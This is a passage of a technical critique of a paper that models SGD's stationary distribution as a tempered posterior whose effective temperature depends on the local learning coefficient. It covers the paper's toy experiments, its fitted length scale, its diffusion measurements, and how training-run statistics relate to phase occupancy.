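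$$p(w) \propto e^{-L_n(w)/D}, \qquad D = \xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $d_s$ measures how fast SGD spreads through the region, and $\xi$ is the length scale over which the model averages. Apart from the prior, this is a tempered posterior with $n\beta = 1/D$. The temperature depends on how freely SGD can move in that region, so the distribution depends on which parameters training can reach as well as on how well they fit the data.

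To test this, they trained many small networks with SGD on a two-class toy dataset and used SGLD to approximate the posterior. SGD favoured one cluster of solutions more strongly than SGLD did. After correction with $\xi = 0.5$, the two distributions nearly agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. But they chose $\xi$ based on how well the theory matched the SGD results, and the SGLD chains could themselves have moved poorly between clusters.

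The fitted value, $\xi = 0.5$, also conflicts with their interpretation that $D$ is higher where $\lambda$ is low, which requires $\xi$ above 1. At 0.5, $D$ rises with $\lambda$, so the more complex regions are hotter.

The result is local, which is its main limit for measuring occupancy. It assumes that $\lambda$ is nearly constant, so it does not cover a region containing two phases with different learning coefficients. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also restrict the claim to plain SGD and to a local steady state "if it exists". Even if SGD samples each phase like a tempered posterior, this does not determine how runs divide between phases.

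Their measurements of movement make global sampling look unlikely in some large networks. For the image classifier ResNet18, the distance travelled grew as the number of steps to the power 0.004, so ten times as many steps took the network only about 1% further. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the power was 0.49, close to the 0.5 of ordinary diffusion. But even ordinary diffusion does not show that a network crosses between phases.

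A set of training runs therefore measures how often training reaches each phase within a given time. If half of 100 runs have grokked by step 50,000, the median escape time is about 50,000 steps, but the posterior may still put nearly all its probability on the generalising phase. Even if the fraction of runs in that phase levelled off at the same value whichever phase they started in, that value would be the phase's occupancy at SGD's effective temperature, not its occupancy under the ordinary posterior.
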